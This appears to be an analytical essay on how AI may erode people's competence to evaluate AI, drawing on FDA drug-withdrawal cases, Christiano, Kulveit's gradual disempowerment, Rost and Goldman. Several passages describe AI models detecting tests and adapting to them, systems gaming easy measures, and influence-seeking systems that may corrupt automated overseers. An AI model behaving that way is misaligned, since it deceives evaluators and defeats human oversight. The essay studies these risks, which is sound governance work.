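# The erosion of human competence to evaluate AI, and what it means for risk governance

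## How risk regimes judge a hazard

Modern societies permit many things that can kill people, including medicines, aircraft, pesticides and nuclear reactors. They rely on specialists to work out how dangerous each one is and what limits would make it tolerable. Those specialists work for regulators, laboratories, audit firms and universities, and often for the manufacturers. The same kinds of institution are now starting to assess artificial intelligence. Some argue that AI will undermine this arrangement because, as the systems grow more capable, people may lose the ability to judge them and come to rely on AI to assess AI. Critics reply that regulators have always depended on experts whose work they could not check, and that AI changes little.

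Choosing between those positions requires some idea of what judging a hazard involves. A risk regime is the set of rules, bodies and practices a society uses to set, check and revise limits on a hazard. Evaluative competence is the ability to tell whether a claim about a hazard is true, what evidence would test it, and what it leaves out.

### The working parts of a regime

The usual description of a risk regime comes from *The Government of Risk* (Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin, 2004), which treats it as a control system with three components: setting a standard, gathering information and changing behaviour. In a thermostat, these correspond to a target temperature, a thermometer and a switch that turns on the heating when the reading falls below the target. The book applies the scheme to nine British regimes, ranging from radon in homes to dangerous dogs (Regulatory Frontlines, *Brief book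 review*, 2019). In the regime for pesticide residue in food, one of the nine, officials set the amount of residue they will accept on an apple, inspectors sample apples, and a grower who exceeds the limit faces a penalty.

Unlike a thermostat, a risk regime needs people at every stage. They have to decide which harms count and how much harm is too much, and no formula settles that. Many people in British government had come to accept that nobody can design risk controls on a purely rational basis, according to *Risk Regulation, Management*, a paper for the public inquiry into children's heart surgery at a Bristol hospital. People also have to choose what to measure and whether to believe the figures a company sends in. When the evidence looks bad, somebody has to decide that it is bad enough to act on, usually over the objections of a party with money at stake. Control systems sometimes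 fail, as the magazine *Risk&Regulation* (2006) pointed out, so a regime also needs a way to deal with its own mistakes.

### One drug, from trial to withdrawal

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth too early. *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) is the fullest record of the drug's history. CDER, the drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote it to argue for taking Makena off the market, but both sides accepted the main trial results.

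The evidence on Makena began with a trial at 19 American university centres between 1999 and 2002, in which the FDA's drug centre had no part. Researchers randomly assigned women to Makena or a placebo injection, and neither the women nor their doctors knew which one each woman received. They planned to enrol 500 women, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in early births (before 37 weeks of pregnancy) from 37% to 25%. A monitoring board recommended stopping the trial after an interim analysis, and the final count covered 463 women. Of those on Makena, 37% delivered early, against 55% of those on placebo.

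When planning the trial, the researchers had expected 37% of untreated women to deliver early. The women on Makena delivered early at about that rate, while the women on placebo did so much more often than expected. Both the drug centre and its outside advisers asked whether the unusually high placebo rate had produced some of what looked like a large benefit.

When a company applied for approval in 2006, the agency first had to decide what would count as success. The trial had measured the date of birth, but parents want a healthy baby. A date can serve as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about, only if it predicts that outcome well enough. The advisers voted 16 to 5 that birth before 37 weeks was not an adequate surrogate. They accepted 35 weeks by 13 to 8 and 32 weeks by 20 to 1, but the trial's results at those earlier marks were weaker. The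 agency twice declined to approve the drug. By the company's third attempt, in 2010, new research had linked births between 34 and 37 weeks to worse outcomes for infants, and the drug centre now accepted birth before 37 weeks as an adequate surrogate.

The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 through its accelerated approval pathway. This pathway allows a drug for a serious condition onto the market if its effect on a surrogate endpoint is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, provided the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit.

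The agency's own statistician, Kammerman, disagreed, concluding in *Statistical Review and Evaluation* that the single trial was not convincing evidence that Makena prevented early births. For example, the drug appeared to work best in women who started it by week 18, but one centre had supplied 44% of those women, so nobody could separate the effect of starting early from the effect of whatever was peculiar to that centre. The medical division still recommended approval, citing the public health need.

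The confirmatory trial, which ended in 2018, enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries. About 61% of them were in Russia and Ukraine, because American women became hard to recruit once they could get the drug by prescription. This time 23% of the women on Makena delivered early, compared with 22% on placebo. Among the newborns, 5.4% in the Makena group died or had one of a list of serious complications, compared with 5.2% in the placebo group.

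Changing behaviour then took more than four years. The drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) records that the two sides read the same pair of trials differently. Covis, by then Makena's owner, argued that the confirmatory trial had enrolled women at lower risk, and it pointed to a subgroup of 87 higher-risk women who seemed to benefit on a newly chosen measure. The drug centre answered that Covis had devised this analysis after seeing the data, and that neither trial gave much sign that higher-risk women responded better. The advisers voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena was effective, and 14 to 1 against leaving it on sale during further study. One of them remarked that a negative trial cannot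 prove a drug useless.

Even then, the law provided only that the agency "may" withdraw a drug in these circumstances, so the commissioner and the chief scientist still had to decide. They chose withdrawal, and the agency ended approval of Makena and eight generic copies as of April 6, 2023 (FDA, 2023). The regime had caught its mistake through a check attached to the original approval, but this had taken twelve years.

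### Judging a drug without knowing how it works

Throughout all this, nobody knew how Makena was supposed to prevent early birth. *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (AMAG Pharmaceuticals, 2018), the drug's official label, listed the mechanism as unknown. Reviewers could still judge the drug, because a controlled trial tests its effects and requires no knowledge of its biochemistry. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure. If one group then does better, the cause is either the drug or luck, and a statistician can calculate how often luck alone would produce a gap of that size.

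Not knowing the mechanism still limits what regulators can conclude. The FDA's briefing explained that doctors poorly understand the causes of early labour, and that some early births may be a response to an unhealthy womb. In such a case, prolonging the pregnancy could harm the baby. This was one reason to doubt that a later birth meant a healthier child, and only a trial that counted sick and dead newborns could settle the question. A trial's results also apply most directly to the kind of patient it enrolled, which is why Covis could argue for years about the patients enrolled in Russia and Ukraine.

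The inner workings of AI systems are hard to understand, but that alone cannot put them beyond regulation, since regulators routinely approve drugs whose workings are also poorly understood. Testing is a better place to look for a difference, because a drug cannot detect that it is in a trial and act differently there, as an AI system might.

### What evaluative competence consists of

The Makena file illustrates the separate parts of competence, starting with understanding the claim. According to its label, Makena reduced early births, but no controlled trial had shown a direct benefit such as fewer deaths or illnesses among newborns. Anyone who confused fewer early births with a proven direct benefit would have misjudged everything that came afterwards.

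The next ability is choosing the test. A single university had supplied 27% of the women in the original trial, so the confirmatory trial capped each site at 15%. It also counted harm to newborns as a main outcome, which the original had not. Interpreting the result is a separate ability. It took some experience to worry about a 55% rate in the placebo group, or to distrust a benefit that appeared in 87 women out of 1,708.

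Noticing what is missing is probably the hardest part, because nothing on the page prompts it. At the FDA's request, the company had gone back to the original trial and calculated an index of death and serious illness among newborns. The index favoured Makena, 11.9% to 17.2%, though the gap was not statistically significant. Kammerman noticed that it covered live births only. A baby who died just after birth at 20 weeks counted as a failure of treatment, and a stillbirth at 20 weeks counted as a success. The omission mattered, as the label's own figures show:

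| Outcome in the original trial | Makena | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of newborns | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| All deaths, including miscarriages and stillbirths | 6.2% | 7.2% |

Most of the apparent advantage disappears in the bottom row.

The last part of competence is the standing to refuse. Kammerman recommended leaving the index off the label, but the index was still on it in 2018. Her doubts about the single trial did not stop the approval either. Standing comes with a post, so a person can have every other part of competence without it. But a regime gets little protection from people who understand the evidence if they cannot refuse or cannot make a refusal binding.

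Much of this ability is tacit knowledge, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, such as riding a bicycle. In drug review, a textbook can state the principle Kammerman cited, that an analysis should include every patient whom the trial randomised. But reviewers learn the habit of asking how a plausible index of newborn health accounts for stillbirths by working through many trials, ideally beside a more experienced colleague. An agency can therefore lose the skill if its staff stop reviewing trials, even if it keeps all its manuals.

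### Judging the hazard and judging the judges

When Kammerman reran the trial's numbers, she was doing first-order evaluation, which means judging the technology itself. Celia Witten, the FDA official who presided over the hearing, also had to do second-order evaluation, which means judging the people, organisations or tools that judge the technology. Before the hearing, she asked both sides which kinds of expertise the advisory panel needed, and the selection process drew on nominations from professional societies. The panel included ten practising obstetricians, one expert in biostatistics and one in epidemiology. The acting commissioner had already made another second-order decision by stepping aside because of her earlier involvement in the case.

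American drug law builds second-order evaluation into its central test. A company must show "substantial evidence" that its drug works, which the statute defines as evidence from adequate studies on which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that it does. A judge who cannot read a clinical trial can still ask whether the experts were qualified. Governments go further when they leave a profession to regulate itself. The Bristol Inquiry's paper lists the profession's expertise and the low cost of gathering information among the strengths of self-regulation, but notes that many people view it with suspicion. Aviation authorities similarly let a manufacturer's own engineers certify parts of an aircraft.

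Every regime has to rely on other people's judgment, since a commissioner cannot personally rerun every trial. But the panel's votes were worth having because some of its members could read the trials for themselves. However many people vouch for one another, some person or test must eventually examine the drug directly. Much of the dispute over AI is about what fills that role, and whether it has to be a person.

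### Three ways competence can fail

Skill loss is a decline in what evaluators can do unaided, because they practise less or never learn. If the FDA let software write its statistical reviews for fifteen years, the drugs would be no harder to judge than before. But the people who used to rebuild a trial's results from patient records would have retired or gone rusty, and their successors would never have done it.

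Outpacing happens when evaluators keep their skill but AI systems become too capable, too numerous or too fast for that skill to be enough. The FDA's statisticians, for example, would be outpaced if they kept their skill but received a thousand applications a week, each resting on an analysis that a good reviewer would need a year to follow.

A misled evaluation goes wrong because the evidence the evaluator sees is suited to passing the test rather than showing the truth. One alleged case is the drug Tavneos, which the FDA approved in October 2021 for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. In April 2026 the FDA's drug centre moved to withdraw it, alleging in *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS* that the application contained untrue statements. According to a summary of the charge by epocrates, a medical reference service, the original analysis of the main trial failed to show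 that the drug worked, and study staff who were no longer blind to the treatment then manipulated the results. The application left out the original analysis. The FDA's formal notice says the agency learned of the withheld information more than three years after approval.

Amgen (2026), which is defending the drug, disputes this, maintaining that re-judging the outcomes of nine patients followed the trial's protocol and that the evidence as a whole supports approval. Others have acted on the concerns. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the trial paper in June 2026, according to Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)*, which announces the drug's removal from the Canadian market. The European Union revoked the drug's authorisation in August, according to Kansteiner (2026) in *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*. If the drug centre is right, its reviewers may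 have read the file well, but it did not contain the analysis they needed.

People often confuse these failures when they argue about AI. If doctors find fewer tumours unaided after a year of working with an AI tool, that is evidence that they have lost skill, but not that the tool has become too capable for a doctor in good practice to check. If an AI model behaves well only when it detects a test, it has misled its evaluators, who may be as skilled as ever. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, can affect people who have lost no skill. The failures also need different remedies. Regular practice might restore a lost skill, but it would not reduce a workload of a thousand applications a week. A larger staff would not have found the missing Tavneos analysis unless someone had thought to demand it. But one failure can make another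 more likely. A reviewer who has not rebuilt a trial from patient records in years is less likely to make that demand.

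## The argument that AI removes a condition every regime needs

Regulators have coped with rusty staff, overwork and dishonest applications before. The case for treating AI as a different kind of threat rests on a further claim, about what would take the human judge's place. It runs as follows:

1. A risk regime depends on judgements about a hazard that accountable people can either make or check.
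2. Advanced AI weakens people's ability to make and check such judgements about AI systems.
3. As that ability weakens, the work passes to AI assessors, meaning AI systems that test, grade, monitor or investigate other AI systems.
4. Finding out whether an AI assessor is reliable takes the same ability that has weakened.
5. A regime can therefore keep its form and lose its function.

Suppose one AI system had reviewed the evidence on Makena and another had checked the review. The advisers could still have met, heard a summary and voted, and the commissioner could still have signed an order. But somebody had to notice that the index of newborn health left out stillbirths. If both systems had missed this and no person had been able to catch it, every formal step would have taken place without protecting anyone from the mistake.

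### Three strengths of the claim

The weak version of the argument is only that oversight gets worse, because people catch a smaller share of errors or take longer to catch them. Either the volume of AI output or the cost of checking it could be enough to cause this. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the amount of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a widening gap between what AI agents can carry out and what people can afford to verify. More money, more staff or better tools would reduce either problem.

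Worse oversight does not always mean more harm. In a hypothetical example, an AI tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer in good practice catches 80, so 20 get through. A better tool makes 20 errors in the same number of cases, but the reviewer is out of practice and catches 6. The reviewer's success rate has fallen from 80% to 30%, yet 14 errors get through instead of 20, so the public is slightly safer.

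In the middle version of the argument, the distinctive problem is that errors go unnoticed. In the same example, the office at first recorded 80 of the tool's 100 errors, which gave it a fair picture of how often the tool went wrong. Now it records 6 of 20, so it will think the tool makes less than a third as many errors as it does. If the 14 missed errors are more serious than the old ones, nobody will know. Experienced programmers already take shortcuts that could produce this result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews research in which some of them treat an AI agent's stated plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. But the middle version holds only if no bad news arrives from any other source, including accidents, rival companies, whistle-blowers and second assessors.

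The strong version of the argument holds that no human check on AI remains. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that each time an institution bypasses people to save money, it becomes less able to exercise judgement, until people lack the expertise and social standing to contest what AI systems decide, even though they keep their votes and formal authority. For this to happen, people would have to lose every means of judging AI systems, in every field that matters, and never regain any of them. It is unclear whether the loss would be permanent. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that existing accounts leave open how long people's capacity to verify lasts and how long it takes to rebuild.

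### Losing the practice that oversight needs

*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 essay published by the World Economic Forum that gives its author's views and not the Forum's, has the simplest explanation of why the ability to evaluate AI would weaken. Once an AI system takes over a task, its overseers lose the practice that kept them skilled. The paradox is that better systems make this worse, because people hand more work to them.

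The essay describes three forces behind the decline. The first is automation bias, as when a radiologist who has seen the AI get a hundred scans right drifts from examining the image to confirming the AI's reading. The second is skill loss. A lawyer who has spent two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may no longer sense when a clause is missing. The third is legal. European data protection law restricts decisions made by machines alone, and regulators insist that human involvement be meaningful, but a law can guarantee only that a person is able to intervene, not that they can tell when to. When they can't tell, the essay argues, their oversight becomes a formality and no longer works as a safeguard.

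Regulators have the same difficulty on a larger scale. The EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law, must draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. The essay attributes this to a shortage of competence outside those organisations rather than to conspiracy.

This is an argument for the weak version and perhaps the middle one. Its remedies include regular practice without the AI and proof that a reviewer can override the system, which would be pointless if the loss were inevitable. The essay also asks whether the overseer could still do the job unaided, which is more than checking often requires. Kammerman, the FDA statistician, had to be able to redo the analysis of Makena, but she did not need to be able to manufacture the drug or run a maternity ward.

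### Why an AI assessor might inherit the fault

Handing oversight to AI can look like the responsible choice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that oversight based on reading a company's reports after the event may decay into formal compliance. The proposed remedy is to monitor systems while they run, using live logs and test results, which is "only really possible through automation". The Mills Review has accordingly recommended that Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, develop an AI-enabled model of supervision.

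In *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later led safety work at a US government institute, explained why the replacement might not help. He began by distinguishing easy-to-measure goals from hard-to-measure ones. Trial and error can teach a system to reduce reported crime, because reports are easy to count. Preventing crime is harder to measure, and one way to reduce reports is to discourage people from making them. For a while, people notice such tricks and improve the measure. As the systems grow more complicated, improving the measure becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand that job to trial and error too, with another measurable target. There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

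The second half of the post concerns systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well on its developers' tests, because doing well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano used the term "immune systems" for efforts to find and suppress this behaviour, and pointed out that they work only while the suppressor understands more than the system it is trying to catch. Once AI systems can outthink people, the immune system has to be automated. If developers build it with the same methods, it might also learn to seek influence.

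This strengthens step 4. It is already difficult to know whether an AI assessor is reliable, and there is now a specific reason to doubt it, since the assessor may have the fault it was built to find. Christiano's post offered no data on whether assessors fail in the same way as the systems they assess.

Christiano's post drew a good objection from a commenter, Carl Shulman, who thought the halfway stage was unstable because people with reasonably well-behaved AI would immediately use it to make better-behaved AI and reverse much of the damage. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that in his median outcome people avoid catastrophe, and the post was about how things would go if they did not. He has since become more worried. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and are already adjusting their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026,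 *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

Even so, his hopes rest partly on AI. In an interview that month, summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The hope, he said, is that AI systems will find the solution themselves. This is roughly Shulman's proposal, and somebody would still have to judge whether the solution is any good.

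### Why institutions might not stop it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons why a regulator that saw this coming might not hire more people, even though it presumably could. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, some of whom can refuse an order. If AI does their work, people lose that source of influence, and voting and consumer choice become weaker too.

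In the paper's account, competition is enough to cause the decline, without a sudden jump in capability or a plot by the machines. A firm that keeps strict human oversight loses to one that does not, and states face similar pressure from rival states. The decline can begin before AI is good enough to take over, because people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. A regime would then run short of new reviewers while it still needs them.

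Kulveit and colleagues expect the outward forms of government to survive. In their scenario, politicians still pass laws and oversight boards still meet, but politicians ask AI systems what to pass and what the law already is. Decisions become too complicated for people to review, and any review "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but steer less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Under relative disempowerment, a regime could easily keep its form but lose its function, and people might not notice any change in their daily lives.

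According to the paper, courts, newspapers and voters cannot be relied on to rescue a failing regulator, because the same incentives act on every institution at once. One institution's influence over another can also do harm as easily as good, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape both policy and public attitudes. Asking the state to fix the economy also makes everyone more dependent on the state.

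Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this story each change makes the next one worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the path may branch or reverse. This is a fair complaint against a forecast, but Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect resistance to fail. Competition would displace those who hold out, and a state with AI-run security forces could shut down protest before it had any effect. The second reason applies only once a state has automated those forces, which leaves time for opposition before then.

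The dispute depends a good deal on whether errors stay hidden. A visible disaster caused by an AI system that assessors had misjudged would produce the sort of backlash Jedlička expects, but many small misjudgements might not if each was cleared by an assessor that everybody trusts.

### Rost on parity of mind

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues that AI removes a condition that theories of government take for granted. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), the first of his two papers of April 2026, he calls this condition cognitive comparability, meaning a rough parity of mind between those who govern and those who are governed. The philosopher John Rawls, for example, held that governments owe citizens reasons they could accept, which assumes that citizens can follow those reasons. Philip Pettit's theory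 of freedom requires that people can contest the decisions that affect them, so they must be able to recognise when a decision is arbitrary.

Rost tests the idea on an imaginary case in which a superintelligent AI holds a limited public office. He applies six requirements:

- legitimacy, or reasons that the people affected could accept
- accountability to a body that can demand answers and impose penalties
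- corrigibility, meaning that outsiders can correct the system or shut it down
- non-domination, meaning that those affected can contest decisions
- subsidiarity, or leaving decisions to the most local level that can handle them
- resilience when part of the arrangement fails

Separate checks normally compensate for one another's failures. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor, and politicians can appoint somebody else. Rost argues that this breaks down when the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen becomes very large. An overseer must be able to evaluate performance independently to understand an explanation, judge the answers at a hearing or know when to impose a penalty. If the overseer loses that ability, all these checks weaken together, so a regime with five safeguards that rely on the same few competent people is less secure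 than one with five independent safeguards.

Rost also distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque when people lack the tools or access to see it, which better tools might fix. It is incomprehensible when people could see all of it and still not understand it. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a determined reader can understand it because judge and reader have the same kind of mind. Rost thinks only incomprehensibility structurally damages legitimacy, and he accepts that this part of his case is far weaker if the problem turns out to be only opacity.

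One difficulty with Rost's argument is that he calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is large enough to degrade the oversight mechanisms that work today. A radical gap therefore degrades them by definition, and whether any real AI system has produced one remains an open question. Rost also faces a related charge of circularity, that he has measured a superhuman machine against standards written for humans. He responds by showing that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions. This answers the charge that the test is rigged, but it does not show how large a gap must be to degrade oversight.

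The imaginary AI also governs, whereas a risk regime governs AI systems. A regulator can give the public clear reasons for a decision about a machine that nobody fully understands, such as "We could not establish that it was safe."

### Six arrangements compared

In the second paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six existing arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of the six requirements. He also asked what keeps overseers from seeing what they need to see, and whether disclosure would fix it. The table lists the arrangements from the smallest gap in ability between overseer and AI system to the largest, except for nuclear inspection, which Rost included as a proposed model for AI.

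| Arrangement | What obstructs the overseer | Does disclosure cure it? | Strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Trade secrecy | Yes | 3 |
| FDA regulation of AI medical devices | Too many devices to review | Partly | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Standards bodies turn ideas such as fairness into technical rules | Partly | 3 |
| Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | AI abilities offer nothing physical to count | No | 2 |
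| UK AI Security Institute | Models detect tests and adapt to them | No | 4 |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Companies set, run and interpret their own tests | No | 6 |

Secrecy is an easier obstacle to evaluation to overcome. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, is a simple statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess if its owner released the details. Disclosure helps less at the UK institute, which tests advanced models before release. Evaluators could have full access to a model and still not know how it would behave in use, because it behaves differently under test. Rost concludes that the kind of obstacle changes as AI systems become more capable.

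The ratings give this only modest support, and Rost openly explains why. He did all the rating himself. The most capable systems in the sample also have the weakest institutions, and he acknowledges that the companies' commitments may score badly simply because they are voluntary. Without those commitments, the counts for the AI arrangements are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which he says would not support even a hypothesis. Ranking the arrangements by the age of the institution would fit the ratings about as well.

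The reasons behind the ratings weaken the case further. The UK institute's one "failing" is for corrigibility, because it has no power to demand information or block a release, but Parliament could grant it that power at any time. Staff cuts of about 15% account for a good deal of the FDA's one "strained". COMPAS predicts no better than untrained volunteers, yet its use is already strained on legitimacy, accountability and non-domination. Rost says that one of his patterns would be refuted if legitimacy and non-domination failed first where the gap in ability was small, and the COMPAS case comes close to that.

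The bottom row of the table also has little to do with superior intelligence. Companies that assess their own work are an old problem, and a law can create an outside examiner. The row above it, on models that adapt to tests, is the one that bears on human competence. Rost seems to agree, since he names the gaming of tests as one of the two findings most likely to hold up if others repeat the exercise.

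### Counting centrifuges

Rost also contrasts AI evaluation with nuclear inspection. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count the centrifuges that enrich uranium, measure isotopes and look for traces of nuclear material. They don't need to be better physicists than the people who run the plant. AI evaluators have no such object to count. They can confirm that a model is able to do a dangerous task by seeing it succeed, but a failure doesn't show that it is unable. Rost therefore argues that an "IAEA for AI" would copy the institution without the kind of evidence that makes it work, and that checking a system's abilities requires an inspector as capable as the system.

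The contrast is real but less sharp than he makes it. Nuclear inspectors cannot prove absence either. Iraq and Libya both had secret nuclear programmes, and the agency changed its methods after they came to light. AI also has physical parts. A treaty could cap the number of AI chips in a building, and inspectors could count them, although the count would reveal little about what the software could do. Inspectors also do not always need to be as capable as the system they inspect, since a person can watch a chess program win without being able to beat it. The remaining difference is that an AI system, unlike a centrifuge, could hide its abilities during an inspection.

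### Where the premises claim too much

According to step 1, a regime depends on judgements of the hazard that accountable people can make or check. Yet some controls need very little judgement. Rost himself observes that a regulator can order a system to be shut down without understanding its internal architecture. A regulator can also put the burden of proof on the developer and refuse permission whenever no one can assess the proof. The FDA twice refused to approve Makena because the company had not made its case.

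Officials who cannot tell a safe system from a dangerous one have to refuse both, and Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that a government could keep doing so while its rivals approved such systems. To permit some systems and refuse others, a regime needs judgement, but it can judge them by their effects, as regulators do with a drug whose mechanism nobody knows.

Step 1 would be more defensible as the claim that accountable people need at least one source of evidence about the hazard that neither the system nor its AI assessors can shape, and enough skill to interpret it. A decline in general expertise may then do limited damage if a good source survives. But even a highly skilled regulator would struggle to assess the hazard if all its evidence came from tests that the system can recognise.

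Step 4 is also too strong. An official could test an AI assessor's reliability by planting known faults in a batch of systems and counting how many the assessor finds. This takes much less skill than finding the faults unaided, but someone must know which faults are worth planting, and the test reveals little about faults that nobody has yet imagined. Some people must therefore keep some of the old ability, though perhaps far fewer people than a regime employs now.

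## The reply that this is ordinary dependence on experts

Few of the people who depend on a risk regime have ever been able to judge the hazard it controls. Some of the officials and advisers who decided the fate of Makena could have recalculated the trial's results, but almost none of the women who took the drug could have. The rival view is that relying on AI to assess AI may be another case of this familiar arrangement, since societies already live with medicines and aircraft that most of their members do not understand. If so, it would be sensible to manage that reliance with the methods that already work on doctors and engineers.

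### Belief on someone else's evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) asked what justifies the many beliefs that people hold without evidence of their own, such as the belief that smoking causes lung cancer. He answered that a layperson has good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe it. This holds even if the layperson has not done the research, could not do it and cannot understand the expert's evidence. Hardwig concluded that it is often irrational to think for oneself, because people who insist on doing so about everything will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who defer to experts.

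Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 sightings of a rare, short-lived particle. It took about 50 person-years to make and improve the equipment and perhaps another 50 to collect the data. Five groups in different places then worked through more than two million photographs. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig argued that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group and to no single member.

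The sociologist Ulrich Beck thought that modern hazards make this dependence especially deep. In his 1986 book *Risk Society*, he pointed out that people cannot see, smell or taste radioactivity or traces of pesticide in food. They learn of the danger only through scientific theories and instruments, so they cannot judge it for themselves. On this account, citizens lost the ability to judge the hazards they face long before AI. Beck saw this as a problem because it gave experts and industry great power over what counts as a danger, and he wanted outsiders to challenge them.

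Hardwig accepted that people can vouch for one another in a long chain, but argued that for the chain to be sound, "it must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". In the physics collaboration, different people could answer for different parts of the work, even though nobody could answer for all of it. If an AI assessor examines an AI system and people can only vouch for the assessor, there may be no person at the end of the chain who holds the evidence. A defender of the rival view can reply that a machine could be the last link, provided people have good reasons to trust it.

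### Five reasons to trust an expert, applied to a machine

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considered what might give a novice good reason to trust one of two experts who contradict each other, when the novice has no opinion on the subject worth relying on and no time to become an expert. The novice could draw on five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who rate experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. An official deciding whether to believe an AI assessor could look for the same five.

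The novice usually cannot check the premises of an expert's argument, so Goldman suggested watching how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some sign that the first knows more. He warned against reading much into quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give them too. Fluency is even weaker evidence about a language model, which can write as smoothly when wrong as when right. Sometimes the official can check the conclusion directly. If an AI assessor reports that a certain input makes a system reveal its users' passwords, anyone can enter the input and look. No such demonstration can confirm a report that the system is safe, so arguments remain useful evidence of faults but are much weaker evidence that there are none.

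Agreement seems to offer safety in numbers, but Goldman showed with a short calculation that it may add nothing. How far a report should change someone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that report if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Suppose, purely for illustration, that assessor X clears 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones. Its clearance has a ratio of 3, so it triples the odds that a system is safe. If a second assessor, Y, then clears the same system, the combined ratio is:

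[P(X clears | safe) ÷ P(X clears | unsafe)] × [P(Y clears | safe and X cleared) ÷ P(Y clears | unsafe and X cleared)]

If Y is as accurate as X and makes its mistakes independently, the second bracket is also 3, and the two clearances together multiply the odds by 9. If Y copies X, it clears everything that X has cleared, so the second bracket is 1 and the odds only triple. The result is the same if Y goes along with X's clearances 80% of the time whether or not the system is safe, because the second bracket is then 0.8 ÷ 0.8. Agreement adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman thought a novice might reasonably expect this of scientists, who run separate experiments and criticise one another's reasoning. Whether an official can expect it of AI assessors with similar designs and training data is an open question that experiments could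 settle.

In Goldman's analysis, appraisals and credentials are another form of agreement, because examiners pass the students who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. An AI assessor's credentials are its test scores and the approval of whoever audits it. They can be no better than the competence of the people who set the tests, so they cannot replace that competence. They may also reveal less than a person's diploma. When a medical student answers a sample of exam questions well, examiners can infer that the student can probably answer others, because they have long experience of how human knowledge fits together. They have much less experience of AI systems, which may solve a hard problem and then fail an easier one.

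An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cited a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. An official can likewise ask who built an AI assessor, and should be wary if a company's own model clears the company's products. But this check covers only the maker's interests. Training may also have given the assessor a bias that its maker did not intend and that would not appear in a statement of funding.

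Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. They work because a claim that only an expert can make today may become obvious to everybody later. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to tell. Somebody who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about eclipses, and a novice can see this without learning astronomy. Track records transfer to AI better than the other four kinds of evidence because they require no assumptions about how the predictor thinks. They fail when the answer comes too late or never, as when an assessor clears a system with a hidden fault and keeps a perfect record until the fault shows.

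An official could therefore have good reasons to trust an AI assessor on matters with visible results and on faults that anyone can reproduce. Those reasons are much weaker grounds for trusting a finding that a new system has no serious hidden fault, which is often the finding a regulator most needs.

### Judging engineers in place of aircraft

Aviation regulators have faced the novice's problem for decades. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, the sociologist John Downer (2009) concluded that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new airliner designs largely by deciding whom to trust.

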